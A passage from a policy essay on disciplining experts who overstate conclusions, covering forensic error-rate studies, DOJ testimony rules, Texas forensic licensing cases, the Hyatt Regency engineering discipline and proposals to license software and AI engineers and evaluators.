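The better known of the fingerprint studies was *Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011), which the FBI helped carry out. The researchers gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. When two prints came from different people, examiners wrongly declared a match in six of 4,083 comparisons of usable prints, or about 0.1%. When the prints came from the same person, examiners wrongly ruled that person out 7.5% of the time, and 85% of them made this mistake at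 least once.

PCAST left out the comparisons that examiners had called inconclusive. It then calculated an upper bound on the error rate, which is the highest true rate that would still give a 5% chance of seeing so few mistakes.

| Study | False matches | Observed rate | PCAST's upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, Ulery and colleagues | 6 in 3,628 | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Fingerprints, Miami-Dade police, 2014 | 42 in 995 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
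| Firearms, Ames Laboratory, 2014 | 22 in 1,443 | 1 in 66 | 1 in 46 |

The Miami-Dade figure is probably too high, because 35 of the 42 mistakes may have been clerical. PCAST concluded that fingerprint comparison was valid, but said jurors should be told that its error rate was substantial and probably higher than they expected. It thought one good study was not enough to show that firearms comparison was valid.

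Treating any of these rates as the chance that a particular match is wrong would be the prosecutor's fallacy again. If examiners compare one print with those of 1,000 people who did not leave it, a rate of 1 in 604 implies one or two false matches. Mayfield's name came from a computer search of a very large collection of prints, and such a search is likely to find innocent people whose prints look similar.

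Ulery and colleagues' results also show that the same examiner can be well calibrated about matches and overconfident about exclusions. With the mix of prints in that study, about 99.8% of declared matches were correct, but only about 90% of exclusions were. An examiner who claimed to be certain of a match therefore exaggerated only a little. The IAI's rule concerned identifications, although a false exclusion can let a guilty person go free or point suspicion at someone else.

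### Objections to the two reports

Prosecutors and the FBI attacked PCAST's report as soon as it appeared. The National District Attorneys Association accused PCAST of usurping the courts' role. PCAST had anticipated this objection and distinguished the scientific question of whether a method works from the legal question of whether to admit it, which is for judges. The FBI said PCAST had overlooked published studies that met the report's own criteria. PCAST asked for them, and the Justice Department later replied that it had no more studies to submit.

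A better objection is that an average from a study may not apply to a particular examiner. In a January 2021 statement, the Justice Department denied that such studies were the only way to establish error rates. Volunteers in a study may be more or less careful than they are at work, and laboratories normally have a second examiner check a match. In Ulery and colleagues' study, a second participant examining the same prints independently would have caught all six false matches. But in Mayfield's case, three FBI examiners examined the print, and the later ones knew what the first had decided. A prosecutor who wants to rely on checking would need to show that the second examiner did not know the first one's conclusion.

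Examiners also felt that their critics were out of date. In *DOJ Uniform Language for Latent Print Reporting/Testimony*, an online discussion among fingerprint examiners, one complained that the Innocence Project had ignored all the research since 2009 and still treated DNA analysis as the gold standard despite calculation errors revealed in 2015. The complaint is partly fair, because Ulery and colleagues' study came after the NAS report and suggests that fingerprint matches are fairly reliable. But the study also measured an error rate above zero, so it doesn't justify claiming a zero error rate.

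### The Justice Department's list of banned phrases

In 2017 the Justice Department let an independent national commission on forensic science expire and moved the work to an internal group led by a former prosecutor. In January 2018 it approved the first of its rules on "uniform language", which told its fingerprint examiners what they could say in reports and in court. The memo, Department of Justice's *Approval of Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports for the Latent Print* (2018), promised a review of the wording at least once a year. Under the revised version, Department of Justice's *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports for the Forensic Latent Print Discipline* (2020), examiners may not:

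- claim that fingerprint examination is infallible or has a "zero error rate"
- claim "absolute or 100% certainty", or a "reasonable degree of scientific certainty" unless a judge or the law requires that phrase
- claim that a print came from one source "to the exclusion of all other sources"
- give a numerical probability that is not based on relevant data
- present the number of examinations they have done as a measure of their accuracy

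The list covers all three types of overstatement from the hair review. But examiners may still announce a "source identification", meaning that they consider the chance of a different source "so small that it is negligible". In *Uniform language for testimony and reporting for fingerprints*, a guide for defence lawyers, Forensic Resources welcomed the bans but thought that the permitted wording still went beyond the data. A 2017 review, cited in comments published by the American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS), supports this view. It found that examiners can rule out most people as the source of a print, but have no scientific basis for estimating how many they could not rule out.

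The Department of Justice's *Testimony Monitoring Framework* (2024), in force since February 2025, requires the laboratory to check what examiners tell the court. An evaluating official watches the testimony, reviews a recording or reads the transcript. The official must assess whether the examiner stayed within the limits of the method and used the approved language, and should normally finish within 30 days. The laboratory then discusses the results with the examiner. Examiners therefore get regular feedback, as the Dutch weather forecasters did, but on their wording and not on whether the match was correct.

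The framework is much less definite about what follows a breach. Each laboratory must have a written procedure for dealing with a "substantive failure", but the framework does not prescribe a penalty. Before deciding that an examiner has failed, the official must consult the lawyer who called the examiner as a witness, usually the prosecutor in a criminal case. The stated reason is to find out whether a court ruling or something else outside the examiner's control caused the problem. If the laboratory finds a breach, it must tell that lawyer and one of its own lawyers. The framework does not require it to tell the defendant or the judge, although prosecutors may have a separate legal duty to disclose the problem.

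These rules bind only the department's staff, but most American forensic examiners work for state or local laboratories. Texas dealt with that gap by licensing individual analysts.

### Federal Rule of Evidence 702

Judges can exclude an expert's opinion regardless of who employs the expert. In federal courts they apply Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which an amendment tightened in December 2023. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), by Daniel Capra, who drafted proposals for the committee responsible, traces the amendment to 2016, when Eric Lander of PCAST asked whether the committee could write official guidance on forensic evidence. Capra explained that it could do so only alongside a rule change, and Lander asked if they could "change a comma".

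Capra proposed a bolder clause that would forbid any expert to "overstate the conclusions" that the method could reasonably support. He gave the committee a digest of cases suggesting that forensic experts had overstated their opinions in about a quarter of the reported federal criminal cases. The Justice Department opposed the clause, arguing that its own uniform language would solve the problem. Capra replied that nobody outside the department could enforce that language, that a later administration could drop it, and that it did not cover state examiners who testify in federal court. He was also unconvinced by the term "source identification", and after explanations at four meetings he still did not understand how it differed from a "match".

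Other committee members worried that if an accident investigator testified that a driver had "definitely" caused a crash, the judge might have to decide whether "definitely" was too strong. Lawyers for both plaintiffs and defendants feared endless arguments about vocabulary. Any professional body that tried to police the wording of AI risk claims would face the same problem, and would need to decide which exaggerations were serious enough to act on.

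The committee compromised. The side calling the expert must now show the judge that the opinion more likely than not "reflects a reliable application" of the expert's methods. The official note adds that forensic experts should avoid claiming "absolute or one hundred percent certainty" if their method is subjective, and that judges should receive an estimate of the method's error rate where possible. The rule would have given a judge good grounds to exclude Grigson's "one hundred percent and absolute". But it applies only in federal courts, and states prosecute most crimes. A judge also might not act unless the other side objects, and an expert whose opinion is excluded can offer it again in the next case.

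### Whether jurors notice the difference

All these rules assume that more careful wording will lead jurors to more careful conclusions. Nicholas Scurich, Brandon Garrett and William Crozier tested this with firearms evidence in two experiments, with about 200 mock jurors for each version of the testimony. The jurors read about a criminal case in which an examiner compared a bullet with the defendant's gun. They were more likely to convict when the examiner declared a match than when the examiner did not. Most of the milder wordings that judges and government bodies had recommended did not reduce convictions compared with traditional language. Only the most cautious version, that the examiner "cannot exclude" the defendant's gun, did so.

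A later experiment produced a similar pattern. Stetson University's *Words Count* (2025) gives the figures from a court ruling that relied on it.

| Examiner's wording | Mock jurors who voted guilty |
|---|---|
| "Identification" | 47.3% |
| "Consistent with" | 47.6% |
| "Cannot exclude" | 32.7% |

Taken literally, "consistent with" is a much weaker claim than "identification", since a bullet could be consistent with thousands of guns. The mock jurors apparently did not interpret it as much weaker, so Laska's fear that people would treat a qualified match as a firm one looks reasonable. The judge in that case barred the examiner from giving an identification opinion, partly because of these results.

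Cross-examination did not affect the verdicts in Scurich, Garrett and Crozier's second experiment either, which counts against Justice White's confidence in *Barefoot* that lawyers could expose weak predictions. The evidence is limited because the mock jurors responded online and did not deliberate together or watch hours of witness questioning. The experiment also concerned guns, and jurors may have different beliefs about fingerprints.

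The results are mildly encouraging for experts who worry that caution will make them less persuasive. CSAFE, a research centre for forensic statistics, quotes the researchers' conclusion that examiners can describe their findings more cautiously "without harming their credibility or conviction rate". But jurors did not find the cautious examiners any more credible for being more accurate. An AI evaluator who replaced "the model is safe" with "our results are consistent with the model being safe" might comply with a code of conduct and leave a minister just as reassured. A professional body would need to test its approved phrases on their intended readers before it punished anyone for not using them.

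## Forensic science: licensing analysts in Texas

In Texas, many forensic analysts need a personal licence, which the Texas Forensic Science Commission can suspend or revoke. The commission has a code of conduct that covers testimony, and it publishes its findings, so Texas is a good place to see whether licensing leads to penalties for overstated conclusions. The heaviest recent penalties have gone to analysts who falsified records.

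### From an arson inquiry to a licence

The Texas legislature created the Forensic Science Commission in 2005, after serious failures at the Houston police laboratory. The governor appoints its nine members: seven scientists or doctors, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. At first the commission could investigate laboratories and publish its findings, but it couldn't punish anyone.

Their best-known early case concerned Cameron Todd Willingham, whom a jury convicted in 1992 of murdering his three daughters by setting fire to their home. Fire investigators had testified that burn marks showed someone had poured a flammable liquid, and Grigson testified for the prosecution at sentencing. Texas executed Willingham in 2004. The Innocence Project then complained to the commission about his case and the case of Ernest Willis, whom Texas had released from death row after similar evidence was discredited.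 Craig Beyler, a fire scientist hired by the commission, reported in 2009 that the investigators had no scientific basis for calling the Willingham fire arson. Days before the commission was due to question Beyler, Governor Rick Perry replaced three of its members, including the chairman, and the new chairman cancelled the meeting.

In July 2011 the state's attorney general decided that the commission could not investigate evidence from before September 2005. According to a summary of the opinion, *TX GA-0866 July 29, 2011*, latent prints (fingerprints left at a crime scene), breath tests and digital evidence were also outside its remit. In its final report that October, the commission made recommendations about fire investigation but did not decide whether anyone had been negligent.

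Governors still have a lot of influence over the commission. The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Fourteenth Annual Report* shows that in November 2025 five of the nine members were serving on expired terms, so the governor could have replaced a majority at short notice.

The Texas Forensic Science Commission (2013) still had no power to make or enforce rules when it reported on a state drug laboratory in Houston in April 2013. In 2015 the Texas Legislature put the commission in charge of accrediting laboratories and created a licence for individual analysts, which became compulsory on January 1, 2019. In 2021 legislators required the commission to publish a code of professional responsibility, although its rules already contained one. The statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, also requires the commission to set sanctions for breaking the code.

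### Who needs a licence

Anyone who performs, reviews or interprets tests in the main scientific disciplines for an accredited laboratory needs a licence. These disciplines are drug analysis, toxicology, DNA and other biology, firearms, and trace materials such as fibres. Applicants must have relevant education, pass an exam and take training in law and professional responsibility.

Licensed analysts must also have their work monitored, usually through proficiency tests in which they examine samples prepared for the test. This gives them some of the feedback that Grigson's profession never required. But a proficiency test normally checks whether the analyst's answer was right, not whether the analyst would overstate its certainty in court.

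Fingerprint examiners, whose association once treated doubt as misconduct, do not need a licence to work in Texas. The commission offers them a voluntary one, but fingerprint examiners who choose not to get it have no licence to lose. The same voluntary licence is open to document examiners, digital evidence analysts, forensic anthropologists and crime scene specialists. The scheme does not cover doctors who perform autopsies, and the commission must dismiss complaints about that work.

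The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Quarterly Meeting Minutes* (2026) for April recorded 1,390 licences. The commission had seven full-time staff and a 2026 budget of about $1.2 million, or less than $900 per licence, which also paid for its accreditation and training work. A licensing body for a small technical occupation need not be very expensive.

### From complaint to sanction

By November 2025 the commission had received 409 complaints and 416 self-disclosures. Texas law requires laboratories to disclose possible negligence or misconduct by their own staff. This requirement partly solves the problem with the neurosurgeons' association, which heard only from people with a grievance. But a laboratory is more likely to notice an altered document than slightly overstated testimony, especially if its other analysts testify the same way.

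The commissioners vote on each case at a quarterly meeting, and most cases go no further. In April 2026 they considered 11 complaints and dismissed nine, often because the complaint concerned an autopsy or did not allege any fault in the forensic work. Of eight self-disclosures, they closed five because the laboratory's own response satisfied them. They opened investigations into two, one about an analyst who had claimed a master's degree she had not completed and the other about an analyst who had claimed pay for hours she had not worked. The remaining self-disclosure, the only one about testimony, concerned how a DNA analyst had explained the strength of a match. The commissioners postponed it while staff asked the laboratory more questions, and it was still on the Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for July.

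If the commissioners decide to investigate, they assign the case to staff or to a panel of at least three members. The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Commission Investigative Reports* lists fewer than 50 final reports from 2011 to October 2025, although the commission had closed about 800 cases by then.

To find professional misconduct, the commission must determine that an analyst deliberately departed from what an "ordinary forensic analyst" would have done, in a way that would substantially affect the integrity of the results. Professional negligence is the same except that the analyst should have known the accepted standard but did not. Neither finding requires the commission to show that the act affected a criminal case. It is enough that the act casts doubt on the analyst or the laboratory.

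The code requires analysts to base conclusions on procedures "supported by sufficient data, standards and controls", to stay within their expertise, and to guard against invalid inferences. It doesn't measure them against ordinary colleagues, a comparison that could have excused the FBI's hair examiners, since nearly all of them overstated their conclusions. The commission can punish a breach of the code without finding negligence or misconduct. It can reprimand the analyst, suspend or revoke the licence, or refuse to renew it. The analyst then has 20 days to appeal to a separate state body, the Judicial Branch Certification Commission.

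The commission cannot compel anyone to hand over documents or answer questions, and nobody it interviews is under oath. Its reports are not admissible in court, and it may not comment on a defendant's guilt.

### Cassandra Cavazos's form

Cassandra Cavazos joined the Harris County forensic laboratory in 2014 as a drug analyst and moved to toxicology in 2019. She kept her licence in both disciplines. To renew it, she needed a form from the laboratory confirming that she was taking proficiency tests in both, but she had not taken a test in drug analysis since 2019.

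In October 2024 the laboratory's quality director signed a form that listed Cavazos under toxicology only, and sent it to the analysts as an editable PDF. In November Cavazos applied to renew her toxicology and drug licences and attached a version of the form that listed her under both disciplines. Two weeks later she asked the quality director whether she should keep the drug licence. The director asked how the commission could have approved it. Ten minutes later Cavazos replied that she had accidentally changed a drop-down menu and saved the wrong version. She later blamed a glitch in the Adobe software.

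The Texas Forensic Science Commission did not believe Cavazos. To make the change, she would have had to open the menu beside her name, scroll most of the way down an alphabetical list, select "Seized Drugs" and save the file. The result matched her application exactly. The laboratory's technicians had closed her only recent complaint about slow software before the director signed the form. She also had a possible motive, because she was worried about failing a difficult toxicology exam and had thought about going back to drug analysis. The commission was also partly at fault, because in 2022 its staff had added drug analysis to her licence at her request without asking for proof of testing.

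The laboratory dismissed Cavazos on January 3, 2025 and reported her to the commission three days later. In April the commission found that she had committed professional misconduct and broken the code by misrepresenting her training. It suspended her licence until the licence expired in January 2026 and said it would refuse to renew it for two more years. The process took just over three months, far less time than the APA took to expel Grigson.

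The commission based its action on a form, although Cavazos had never testified and the laboratory did not believe that any of her results were wrong. KPRC 2's *Harris County toxicologist fired for untruthfulness could impact more than 1200 court* (2025) reported that her dismissal could still affect more than 1,200 cases, because defence lawyers could use it to question evidence she had handled.

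### What the commission punishes

Between January 2025 and April 2026, the commission adopted seven final reports. Three were about altered records, one was about a conflict of interest, and one was about testimony in court. The other two dealt with allegations at a private DNA laboratory and a complaint about drug testing in Tyler. At least three of the seven led to sanctions.

| Licence holder | What the commission found | Sanction |
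|---|---|---|
| Cavazos, toxicologist in Harris County | She altered a form to show proficiency testing in a second discipline | Suspension, with no renewal until January 2028 |
| Toxicologist at a state laboratory in Houston | He testified in a biased and misleading way | Reprimand, with recommended retraining and monitoring |
| DNA analyst in Dallas | He altered a printed chart to hide contamination | Suspension, with no renewal until May 2031 |

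The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Final Report on Self-Disclosure No. 24.29* (2025) describes the third altered record, a random-number form that an analyst in Weslaco changed to avoid extra work or an error report. The Commission's *Quarterly Meeting Minutes* (2026) for January describe the conflict of interest case, in which a drug analyst had a romantic relationship with a prisoner serving a sentence for trafficking methamphetamine.

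None of the three sanctions in the table was for an overstated conclusion, though the Houston toxicologist's came closest. According to the Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Final Report on Complaint No. 24.45* (2025), he had emailed a prosecutor about two unfinished inquiries into his mistakes and said that the defence lawyer "should not be aware" of them. When that lawyer asked him about the email at a later trial, he referred to "the things I was hiding". He also agreed that he appeared to be advocating for the prosecution. He told the commission that he had been tired, hungry and frustrated. The commission decided that his failure to disclose the inquiries was neither negligence nor misconduct, because his laboratory's policy did not clearly require disclosure. But it reprimanded him under the code for how he had testified.

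The complaint also accused him of testifying beyond his expertise. He had told the jury that acetone in a blood sample could come from drugs, among other sources, but could not name one when the defence lawyer asked. He later gave the commission a wrong answer to the same question. The commission rejected this charge and recommended retraining. That seems fair, since he had said only that drugs were a possible source. Still, the commission punished him for what it could prove from his own words, and treated the gap in his knowledge as a training problem.

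His entry in the Texas Forensic Science Commission's public register, *Licensee Details*, links to the report, so any lawyer can find the reprimand, which was not true of the reprimands the APA sent Grigson.

The Dallas case shows why falsified records are easier to punish than overstated conclusions. In October 2025 the analyst tested a DNA sample that should have come from one person but contained traces of another. He used Photoshop to remove the traces from the printed chart and gave it to a colleague to check. Another colleague had happened to open the original electronic file the day before, and the printed chart did not match it. The Texas Forensic Science Commission acknowledged in its *Final Report on Self-Disclosure No. 25.66* (2026) that the contamination might otherwise have gone undiscovered. The analyst admitted the change to his managers but did not respond to the commission,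 which didn't need his cooperation because it had both versions. An overstated conclusion can be checked by a similar comparison only if someone has already decided how strong a conclusion the evidence allows.

The commission has sometimes acted in response to poor testimony. In 2019 it found a DNA analyst professionally negligent for giving incorrect testimony in hearings before a murder trial, and The Daily Texan reported that she resigned. But such cases are a small part of its work.

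### Joe Bryan and the witnesses without licences

The commission's clearest finding of overstated testimony concerns a case from before Texas licensed analysts. In 1985 someone shot Mickey Bryan, a teacher, at her home in Clifton, Texas. Her husband Joe, a school principal, was attending a conference in Austin, about 120 miles away. The main physical evidence against him was a flashlight from his car with small specks on it. Robert Thorman, a police detective with about a week's training in interpreting bloodstains, testified that the specks were blood thrown back by a close-range gunshot. Two juries convicted Joe Bryan, the second after an appeals court overturned the first verdict.

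The commission accepted a complaint about the case and found in its final report, published in October 2018, that Thorman's bloodstain analysis was not accurate or scientifically supported. Thorman had by then conceded in a sworn statement, "My conclusions were wrong." Texas's highest criminal court still refused Bryan a new trial, and he was paroled in 2020 with his conviction intact.

The commission did not sanction Thorman. He had no licence, because the licensing scheme began three months after the report. The law in force when the complaint arrived also prevented the commission from deciding whether anyone had been negligent in a field without accreditation, such as bloodstain analysis. The commission now offers bloodstain analysts a licence, but it is voluntary.

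Texas was among the first states to follow the FBI in re-examining microscopic hair analysis, which the Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Second Annual Report* lists among the Commission's reviews of whole disciplines. Here too, reviewers could identify testimony that went too far and alert the people affected, but licensing, which might have given them power over examiners, was still years away.

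When experts have overstated their findings, the commission has tended to correct practice across the field instead of punishing the witness. In 2016 it recommended that Texas courts stop admitting bite-mark comparisons until researchers had shown they worked. After a 2024 report on firearms evidence, it set up a group of examiners, lawyers and statisticians. The group is preparing tables to show lawyers how reliable the method is under different conditions. It has also approved policies for blind verification, a safeguard missing in Mayfield's case, in which a second examiner checks a comparison without knowing the first one's conclusion.

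This is probably the better response when most of a profession shares the same bad habit, since punishing one examiner would leave the others testifying as before. It also gives a future tribunal a standard to enforce. Once the tables exist, an examiner who claims much more than the tables support will find it harder to argue that everyone does it.

### England's regulator

England and Wales chose to regulate organisations. They once had a voluntary register of individual practitioners, run by the Council for the Registration of Forensic Practitioners, but it closed in 2009. By then the government had appointed a Forensic Science Regulator, who set standards but had no legal power to enforce them. The Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 gave the regulator that power, and the first statutory code took effect in October 2023.

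The code sets requirements for each type of forensic work, and for many types the organisation must hold accreditation. Each organisation must also name a senior person who is accountable for meeting the code. If the regulator believes someone's work creates a substantial risk of prejudicing an investigation or trial, it can investigate and issue a notice requiring changes or stopping the work. The person or organisation can appeal to a tribunal, and the regulator can ask the High Court to enforce the notice. Breaking the code is not itself an offence, but a court may take it into account.

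The English regulator can direct a notice at an individual, but it does not license analysts or keep a list of reprimands. An analyst who leaves one accredited laboratory can therefore apply to another without a disciplinary record from the regulator. Texas can track an analyst from job to job through the licence. However, the English code covers fingerprint comparison, for which Texas does not require a licence. A fingerprint examiner who overstates a match in England puts the laboratory's accreditation at risk. An examiner who does so in Texas may have no compulsory licence and may work in a laboratory that did not need accreditation for fingerprint comparison.

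## Engineering: personal licences and the attempt to extend them to software

The Texas forensic commission disciplines analysts for their own work. American engineering law goes further by requiring a licensed engineer to put a personal seal on the plans for a building, which makes that engineer answerable for the whole team's work. Engineering boards can also often use an established calculation to check whether a design was adequate, an advantage the tribunals in Meadow's and Squier's cases lacked. Most people who write software have never needed such a licence, and anyone who wants to require one for people who build AI has to address the reasons why.

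### The licence and the seal

Each American state licenses its own engineers. Knight and Leveson, in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, describe the usual route. An applicant earns a four-year degree from an accredited programme, passes an eight-hour exam on the fundamentals of engineering, works for four years, passes a second exam on professional practice and supplies recommendations from licensed engineers. Most states then grant a licence as a "Professional Engineer" (PE) without naming a speciality. Engineers must judge for themselves whether they are competent to take on a job, and the state can fine them or revoke their licences if they go beyond their competence.

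Under the Missouri law of 1978, an engineer's seal was the legal equivalent of a signature. An engineer who sealed any of the plans became responsible for the whole engineering project, unless they attached a statement disclaiming responsibility for the other documents. It was a crime to seal plans that someone else had prepared without the engineer's immediate personal supervision. Only the person who authorises a design needs a licence, even if hundreds of people work on it.

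The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a voluntary association, also has an ethics rule that allows members to give technical opinions in public only if they know the facts and are competent in the subject. The rule applies more clearly to someone who speaks outside their field, as Meadow did on statistics, than to a competent engineer who exaggerates. It binds only NSPE's members, and a state board that polices public statements may violate the First Amendment, as Oregon's did in the case of Mats Järlström.

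### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On July 17, 1981, two suspended walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. Jack Gillum's firm had done the structural engineering. His employee Daniel Duncan had been in direct charge of the work, and the drawings bore Gillum's seal. The fullest account of how they were disciplined is the appeal judgment by Smith (1988) in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors*.

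One walkway was on the fourth floor and the other hung directly below it on the second. In the original design, six steel rods ran down from the roof through both walkways, and each walkway rested on its own connections to the rods. Havens Steel, which was making the steelwork, ran into fabrication problems and proposed two sets of rods instead, one to hold up the fourth-floor walkway and the other to hang the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor one.

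The change can be compared to two people hanging from a rope. If both grip the rope, each pair of hands supports one person. If the lower person instead holds the upper person's ankles, the rope carries the same weight, but the upper person's hands now support two people. The hotel's fourth-floor connections corresponded to the upper person's hands. The walkways together weighed 142,000 pounds. If they weighed the same and the load was evenly spread, each of the six fourth-floor connections would have carried about 11,800 pounds in the original design and 23,700 in the new one, with nobody on the walkways. The connections in the original drawings had not met the city's building code either.

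Nobody did the calculation that would have revealed this. Duncan said he had expected Havens to design the connections, while Havens took Duncan's drawings to mean that Duncan had already designed them. When a technician at Gillum's firm questioned the change, Duncan replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". An architect also asked whether the new arrangement was sound, and Duncan said it was. He later testified that he had done one of the necessary calculations, but the firm had no record of it.

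The firm had another chance to find the problem. After the lobby's roof collapsed during construction because of poor workmanship, the owner paid the firm to check the design of the whole lobby. Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel. The firm then reported that it had checked the suspended walkways and found them satisfactory, but it had checked only the roof steel.

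Missouri's licensing board brought its complaint in February 1984. A state commission heard 27 days of evidence and found both engineers guilty of gross negligence and misconduct, and the board revoked their licences and the firm's. The Court of Appeals upheld the revocations in 1988. That year the Wisconsin Examining Board of Architects, Professional Engineers, Designers, and Land Surveyors (1988) accepted the surrender of Gillum's registration there and barred him from reapplying without its approval. Discipline in one state can therefore affect an engineer's registration in another, though in this case that happened more than six years after the collapse.

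The engineers argued that engineers customarily relied on the steel company to design connections. Smith answered that custom could not override a statute that made the sealing engineer responsible. Smith also thought that, given the statute and the building code, the commission did not need expert witnesses on acceptable practice. Any competent engineer could calculate the load on a connection and compare it with what the code required.

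Smith wrote that the engineers could be disciplined "whether or not any collapse subsequently occurred", because their offence was conscious indifference to their duty. In Meadow's case, by contrast, the majority of the English judges let the outcome of the trial affect how serious they thought the misconduct was.

The commission's finding closest to overconfidence was that Duncan was guilty of misconduct for assuring the architects that the connection was safe when he didn't know whether it was. He had not done the work that would have justified any assurance, so the commission did not have to show that he knew the connection was unsafe or decide how confident he should have been.

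An AI tribunal could use only part of this method. No equivalent of a building code specifies how many attacks a model's safeguards must withstand, and no formula calculates a safe limit from test results. But a board needs no theory of AI risk to judge a false report like the one about the lobby. It could already punish an evaluator that claims to have tested the released version of a model when its records show that it tested only an earlier one. However, the seal doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the work. The commission found that Gillum had sealed a crucial drawing without reviewing it or making sure that someone else had.

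### The industrial exemption

The board could revoke the licences of Gillum, Duncan and their firm, but Missouri did not require engineers to be licensed if they worked full-time for a manufacturer on its own products. Smith reads this exemption as putting a steel fabricator's employees beyond the board's discipline, even though Havens, the fabricator in this case, had proposed the change to the rods.

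Nearly all states have a similar rule, known as the industrial exemption. It is the main reason relatively few American engineers hold a licence. Knight and Leveson reported that in 2001 about 40% of civil engineers were licensed, the highest share of any field, compared with 10% of electrical engineers. The usual defence of the exemption is that manufacturers are already liable for their products. The mechanical engineers' society, ASME (2014), supported it partly because engineers who work across state lines face different requirements in each state. ASME said it would reconsider if most boards made it easier to recognise one another's licences.

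NSPE's *Licensure Exemptions* (2023) calls for states to abolish such exemptions, arguing that someone in the chain of decisions should have an overriding duty to safety. NSPE represents licensed engineers, who would gain work from the change, but some evidence supports its position. In September 2018, a gas company's crews in the Merrimack Valley, Massachusetts, replaced an old main without moving the lines that sensed its pressure. High-pressure gas then flooded a low-pressure network, and the explosions and fires killed one person, injured at least 28 and damaged 131 structures. According to NCEES, the council that runs the licensing exams, federal investigators concluded that the company would probably have noticed the omission if every department had reviewed the plans and a licensed engineer had approved them. Because that finding combines two safeguards, it can't show how much the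 engineer's approval would have achieved alone.

The NTSB, which investigated the Merrimack Valley gas explosions, asked 31 states to require an engineer's seal on public utility drawings. CBS News' *NTSB Recommends Stronger Gas Regulations After Merrimack Valley Explosions* quotes the complaint that every state requires a licence to cut hair. ENR reported that Massachusetts adopted the seal requirement only after the explosions.

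The Texas exemption covers employees' research, development and design of their company's products, as the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors quotes it, and the Texas Occupations Code's *Employee of Private Corporation or Business Entity* (2001) lists computer software among those products. An AI developer's employee who trained a model in Texas, or tested it before release, would therefore almost certainly need no engineering licence. However, the law lets the board require a licensed engineer's seal on particular products if public safety demands it, and on paper those might include an AI model.

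If legislators licensed AI work on the usual engineering pattern, the exemption would cover the staff who write a developer's own risk reports, because they are employees working on the company's product. METR's reviewers are outsiders and might need a licence. A board could then discipline METR for overstating a criticism of Anthropic's risk report, but not Anthropic's employees for overstating the conclusion that METR was criticising.

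### Licensing software engineers

In 1998, Texas became the first state to license software engineers. Its engineering board wanted to protect public safety. ACM, the computing society, set up a panel to decide whether to help, and in May 1999 its governing Council decided to oppose licensing for the time being. *Not Now, Not Like This*, an article in the society's magazine, gives the Council's reasons.

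The Council's main objection was that nobody knew how to write an exam that would show a person could produce safe programs. Structural engineers have building codes, but programmers had no equivalent, nor even an agreed vocabulary for describing whether a program was structurally sound. The Council feared that the public would take ACM's help with licensing as an endorsement, which would "lull people" into thinking that the profession knew how to keep them safe. ACM's support would itself have been an overconfident claim. The Council also expected the Texas scheme to do little for safety, because it applied to consultants and not to employees of the companies that produced safety-critical software.

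ACM's panel was divided. Some members thought the states would license software engineers whatever ACM did, so ACM should help them do it well. Others hoped licensing would force the field to mature. The Council decided that the likely harm outweighed any benefit. Some Council members also suspected that the engineering bodies wanted control of a growing occupation and its fees. They may have been right, but ACM also had an interest, because many of its members would have had to pay those fees and sit the exams.

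Knight and Leveson then led a separate ACM task force on software in safety-critical systems, which unanimously reached the same conclusion in more detail. It found no agreed and comprehensive body of knowledge for such work, and little scientific evidence about which techniques worked. Even if experts could agree on an exam, updating it would typically take three years. Legal challenges had led the exam body to use only multiple-choice questions, a poor way to test judgement about safety. The exam on fundamentals covered thermodynamics and fluid mechanics, which few programmers study. Legislators would also have to decide whether testers, managers and people who configure other companies' software were practising software engineering.

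Supporters kept pursuing licences for software engineers anyway. Texas at first accepted experience alone, but in 2006 it began requiring applicants to take an exam in another branch of engineering. Laplante predicted in *Safe and secure software systems* that at least ten states would require licences for certain software engineers by 2013, and that probably all would within a few years. NSPE, the Texas board and two bodies representing electrical and computer engineers developed a software engineering exam, which NCEES first offered in 2013.

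Only 81 candidates took the software engineering PE exam in its first five annual sittings, according to NCEES. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) compares the number of first-time takers for various exams.

| Exam | First-time candidates in a year |
|---|---|
| Chemical | 317 |
| Architectural | 90 |
| Industrial and systems | 65 |
| Naval architecture and marine | 55 |
| Agricultural and biological | 37 |
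| Software | 15 |

Only 19 people registered for the April 2018 sitting, and NCEES had already decided to end the exam after April 2019. IEEE-USA, which had helped develop it, blamed the general exam that candidates had to pass first. Tim Miller of NCEES said, more basically, that people had little incentive to take the exam if state boards weren't regulating the profession. Software engineers who still want a licence can take the computer engineering exam, which includes some software design.

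These numbers show that software engineers did not need the licence, but not that a compulsory licence would fail to improve software. Employees were mostly exempt, and employers had little reason to demand a qualification that almost nobody held. A voluntary credential for AI auditors could fail for the same reason unless a government, insurer or customer required it. The prediction that every state would soon require licences is also a small example of overconfidence about regulation.

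### Licensing people who build AI

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, argues in *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023) that the licence should be compulsory. Sharma reasons that regulators lack the expertise to keep up with AI and that lawsuits come too late, so the law should start with the engineers who make the design decisions. They would need approved training, and a professional tribunal could suspend or remove them. The licence would also protect them from pressure by their employers, because an engineer whose boss wanted to skip a safety check could reply that doing so would be malpractice.

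Sharma's longer version, *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), proposes a federal licensing board that includes members of the public. The licence would cover people who build commercial AI products, but not academic researchers or open-source contributors. The board would decide whether testing models counts as AI engineering, so evaluators might need a licence. Forecasters would not need one, since they don't build anything. Most of the relevant engineers are employees, so the proposal would achieve very little if legislators added the usual industrial exemption.

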